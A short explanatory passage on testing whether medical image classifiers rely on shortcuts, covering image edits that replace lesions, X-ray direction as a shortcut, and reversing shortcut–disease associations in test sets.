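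As in deletion tests, the edited images should resemble the classifier's training images, for example with healthy tissue in place of the lesion. If training also altered pixels, the test should use a different kind of alteration, since the classifier may have learned to ignore only the kind used in training.

A shortcut such as the direction of an X-ray can't be covered up, because it isn't confined to one region of the image. The best test is to X-ray the same patients from both directions and compare the classifier's outputs. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can reverse the association between the shortcut and the disease in the test set, as Viviano and colleagues did, though the result also depends on how well the classifier recognises the disease.
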